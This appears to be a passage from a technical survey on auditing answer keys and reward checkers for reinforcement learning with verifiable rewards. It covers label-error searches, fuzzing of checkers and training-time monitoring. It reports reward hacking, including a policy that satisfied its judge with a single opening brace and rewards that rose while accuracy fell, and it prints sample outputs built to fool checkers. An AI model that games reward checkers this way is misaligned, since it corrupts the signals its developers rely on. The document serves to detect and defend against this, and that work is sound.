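Random sampling measures the error rate but is an inefficient way to repair a key, because most of the work goes into confirming right answers. Jin and colleagues first had OpenAI's o3 look for suspicious items. For each item, it wrote small test queries, ran them on the database, and reported what seemed wrong. It flagged 274 of the 498 items, and the researchers confirmed 228 of those flags, or 83%. The model cost $0.44 per item, or about $220, not counting the experts' time.

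An auditor needs a second search to estimate how many errors such a search misses. The model found 138 of the 161 errors that Arcwise's experts had reported, or 86%. If the 228 errors it found were also 86% of all the errors, the total would be about 265, close to the 263 that the researchers knew of after a further search by hand. This estimate assumes that the model and the experts miss errors independently. If some errors are hard for both to find, the true total is higher.

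Confident learning searches for label errors in a similar way when each label is one of a few classes. It trains a classifier on part of the data and uses it to predict the rest, so no prediction comes from a model trained on that item's label. For each class, it averages the classifier's probability for that class over the items with that label. It then flags any item whose probability for a class other than its label exceeds that class's average. For example, if items labelled Autos have an average Autos probability of 0.8, a post about power windows that is labelled Computer but has an Autos probability of 0.9 is probably mislabelled.

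This works well for scattered mistakes, but not if the classifier has learned the rule that produced the labels, as Dong and colleagues' classifiers had learned the seed words. When answers don't fall into fixed classes, as in mathematics, an auditor can compare the key with a strong model's answers, but this misses any mistakes the two share.

The number of errors a search finds also depends on who confirms them. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) describes a targeted search of HH-RLHF, a public collection of human preferences between chatbot replies. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged 31.5% of the flagged items to be errors, compared with 18.4% of random ones, so the search was useful. Gemini confirmed 191 errors in total, but at least two of three models from different companies agreed on only 118, and all three agreed on only 38. A developer could report any of these three counts for the same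 data.

For preference data, a partial-input baseline that predicts the preferred reply without seeing the prompt can also reveal a shortcut present throughout the answer key, but it does not identify which entries are wrong.

### Testing the checker before training

Software engineers look for faults in a program by fuzzing, which means feeding it many altered inputs to see where it fails. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, applies this to reward checkers in five stages:

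1. Write a few tasks with known answers.
2. Generate misleading outputs of several kinds, such as a wrong answer that mentions the right number.
3. Run each output through the checker and through a stricter reference version.
4. Save both decisions.
5. Study the cases that the checker accepts and the reference rejects.

On the apple question, where the right answer is 15, one such output might be "15 looks plausible, but the final answer is 12." A checker that reads the first number accepts it. Ray built a deliberately weak checker of this kind, which accepted 100 of 120 wrong outputs. Requiring a marked final answer reduced the number accepted to 28, and a tighter numerical tolerance reduced it to none. For code, a checker that treated printed text as proof of success accepted 55 of 100 wrong programs. Checking the returned value reduced that number to 26, and hidden tests rejected the rest.

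These checkers were faulty by design, so the rates are weak evidence about real ones. The widely used math-verify accepted 10 of 60 wrong outputs. All ten mentioned the right number in running text without marking it as the final answer. Whether accepting them is a bug depends on the format the developer wants to enforce. A stricter checker accepted none of them, but it failed to parse more of the outputs than math-verify did.

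A checker's low error rate can be misleading. One validator for structured data accepted none of 80 wrong outputs, but it had failed to parse any of them. Auditors should therefore report how many outputs a checker was able to judge.

Fuzzing of this kind runs on an ordinary computer before any expensive training, but somebody has to think of the misleading outputs. Huang and colleagues' policy learned to satisfy its judge with a single opening brace, which few people would have thought to try. Ray used simple search programs with access only to the reward, rather than training a language model, and they found flaws quickly. With the careless mathematics checker, they needed at most two attempts in 94 of 100 trials, although they chose from a prepared set of outputs.

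Fuzzing mainly looks for false positives, while Xin's *Where the Verifier Fails* concentrates on false negatives by rewriting correct answers in ways that cannot change their meaning. A checker that accepts an expression but rejects it with a full stop added has made a mistake, and nobody needs to judge the case by hand. Xin applied 43 kinds of change to 4,990 answers and collected 307,420 verdicts from four checkers.

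Sorting the failures by category made them much easier to fix. Spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the failures under math-verify's default settings, although developers had blamed one well-known checker's failures on the difficulty of parsing mathematical notation. Xin also separated rejections from crashes. One checker returned no verdict on 12.7% of the correct rewrites and accepted the rest.

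The audit does not show how much these failures would matter in training, because a policy may rarely end its answers with a full stop. A developer can weight the categories by how often they occur in the policy's own outputs. Neither kind of audit tests whether the stored answers are correct, so even a perfect checker will still reward outputs that match a wrong key.

### Checks during training

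Training logs contain every output and every reward, but they are not enough on their own to identify which rewards were mistaken. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove this in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* by comparing two situations in which the checker gives exactly the same rewards. Every rewarded answer is right in the first situation, while some are wrong in the second. Because training uses only the rewards, it runs identically in both and produces the same logs. Any alarm that uses only the logs will therefore go off equally often in both.

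The proof covers only alarms that use no other information about correctness. A mathematician who reads the answers adds such information, and so does a stronger model. Even the flip rate, which Lin and colleagues use as a warning in majority-vote training, is useful only because earlier runs with known answers linked it to losses.

When Moya and colleagues trained a language model against an imperfect checker, the reward rose while accuracy fell, as in several earlier experiments. They reversed the decline by auditing some of the rewarded answers and using the results to correct the training updates.

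A developer can track the true reward with a held-out set of questions that independent people have labelled. With 500 questions and an accuracy near 50%, the 95% interval is about 4.4 percentage points either way, so small changes between two checkpoints may be noise. The set also becomes less reliable if the developer keeps using it to choose settings.

The random sample from before training can also provide a second test. Suppose the auditors relabelled 1,000 entries and found 80 wrong ones. The developer can keep those 80 questions out of training and regularly measure how often the policy gives the labeller's wrong answer to them. A rise from 10% to 30% would mean that the policy has learned a general habit that produces the labeller's mistakes, since it never saw these entries in training. If matches rise only on wrong entries that remained in the training set, the policy has more likely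 memorised them. With 80 questions, the test can detect only fairly large changes, and only for the kinds of mistake in the sample.

### Keys without a record

An auditor who guesses a simple labelling rule can easily confirm it, even without a record of how the labels were made. If the auditor suspects that a labeller multiplied the numbers in each question, they can multiply those numbers too and check whether the results match the key, especially where the key is wrong.

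A language model is harder to recognise. The closest research concerns distillation, in which a student model trains on a teacher's outputs. In *Who Taught You That?*, Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) trained the small model GPT-2 on outputs from five possible teachers and tried to identify each student's teacher. Comparing overall wording did hardly better than guessing. Short sequences of grammatical categories, such as a noun followed by a verb, identified the teacher 51% to 71% of the time, depending on the task, compared with 20% by chance.

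Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, got much better results by comparing the student with an earlier version of itself. They measure how well each version predicts a candidate teacher's text, using the average negative log-probability per token, where lower is better. Suppose this value fell from 1.2 to 0.8 for teacher A's text during training, and from 0.7 to 0.6 for teacher B's. The student still predicts B's text better, but its prediction of A's text improved more, so A is the likelier teacher. This method identified the right teacher from ten candidates for all seven publicly released models in the main test.

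Such tracing probably would not work for an RLVR key, which usually contains only final answers and leaves the policy to write its own reasoning. When Rawat and colleagues had the teacher's final answers but not its reasoning, their accuracy fell to zero. Their method also had trouble determining whether the true teacher was among the candidates. A cutoff chosen on their own students was right 85.5% of the time on those students, but only 53.6% of the time on the public models. *Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (2025) also finds the true teacher only to some extent, and because it traces individual sentences of a student's reasoning, it faces the same obstacle when there is no reasoning to trace.

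The wrong entries may offer a better clue. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two closely related Llama models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time. An auditor could therefore ask several candidate models the questions that the key gets wrong and see which one repeats its mistakes. Kim and colleagues did not test this method, and it could easily mislead, because two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, shared more than 99% of their wrong answers.

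### Auditors that share the labeller's mistakes

Without knowing where the labels came from, a developer also cannot tell whether an auditor model is related to the labeller. Across all pairs in the comparison of 71 models, when both models were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing among the three wrong options.

Suppose an auditor model answers each question itself and flags the key wherever the two differ. Suppose also that it gets half of the labeller's wrong answers wrong too. If it chose among the wrong options at random, it would miss about 17% of the errors. At the average rate of agreement it would miss 30%, and at the rate of the two Llama models, almost half.

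Using a model from another company does not reliably avoid shared mistakes. Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more mistakes, but so did more accurate models, even unrelated ones. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) measured shared errors on a scale where 1 means two models are wrong on exactly the same items. A large Qwen model and a Gemma model from Google scored 0.78, the highest of any pair. In that experiment, switching to a different size within the same family gave more independent errors than switching to a different family. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that two different kinds of judge also tended to be wrong in the same places.

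Larger panels have the same weakness. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine judges disagreed with the benchmark's label on 51 items, about 5% of the total. Independent judges would have done so on fewer than one. In about half of these cases, the judges saw a contradiction where the benchmark had none. If the benchmark is right, a developer who trusted a unanimous panel would have replaced 51 correct labels with wrong ones.

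Testing the auditor model directly is more reliable than guessing from the models' names how well it will do. The auditor can check the same random sample that people have relabelled, without seeing their answers. The share of known errors it finds estimates the share it will find in the rest of the key.

### What to report

Gupta and Joshi end *Checking the Checkers* with a reporting protocol, so that readers can compare experiments and judge how much to trust them. The table lists its main items.

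| Subject | What researchers should report |
|---|---|
| Checker | Its name, version and settings, how many outputs it can judge, and which checker graded the final tests |
| Checker's errors | False positives and false negatives on the policy's own outputs, at the start and end of training, and attempts to fool any model judge |
| Training | True reward beside training reward, the best and final checkpoints, pass@k, and variation between runs |
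| Tests | More than one model family, controls with random and format-only rewards, benchmarks newer than the model, and results for each question and category |
| Labels without a trusted reference | The share of correct rewards as well as the share of correct labels |
| Data | Audited reference labels, and published verdicts and code |

Most of these items address a failure in a particular experiment. For example, the controls would have revealed the gains from coin-flip rewards, and measuring errors at the end of training would have revealed that the judge accepted an opening brace. Labels without a trusted reference require both numbers because the two can differ widely, as they did in TTRL.

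The protocol covers checkers more thoroughly than labellers. It includes auditing the labels, but not reporting who or what wrote them, how the developer filtered them, or whether the labeller and the policy descend from the same model. Two answer keys with 5% wrong entries could therefore look equally good in a paper, even if one contained scattered typing errors and the other the policy's most common mistakes.
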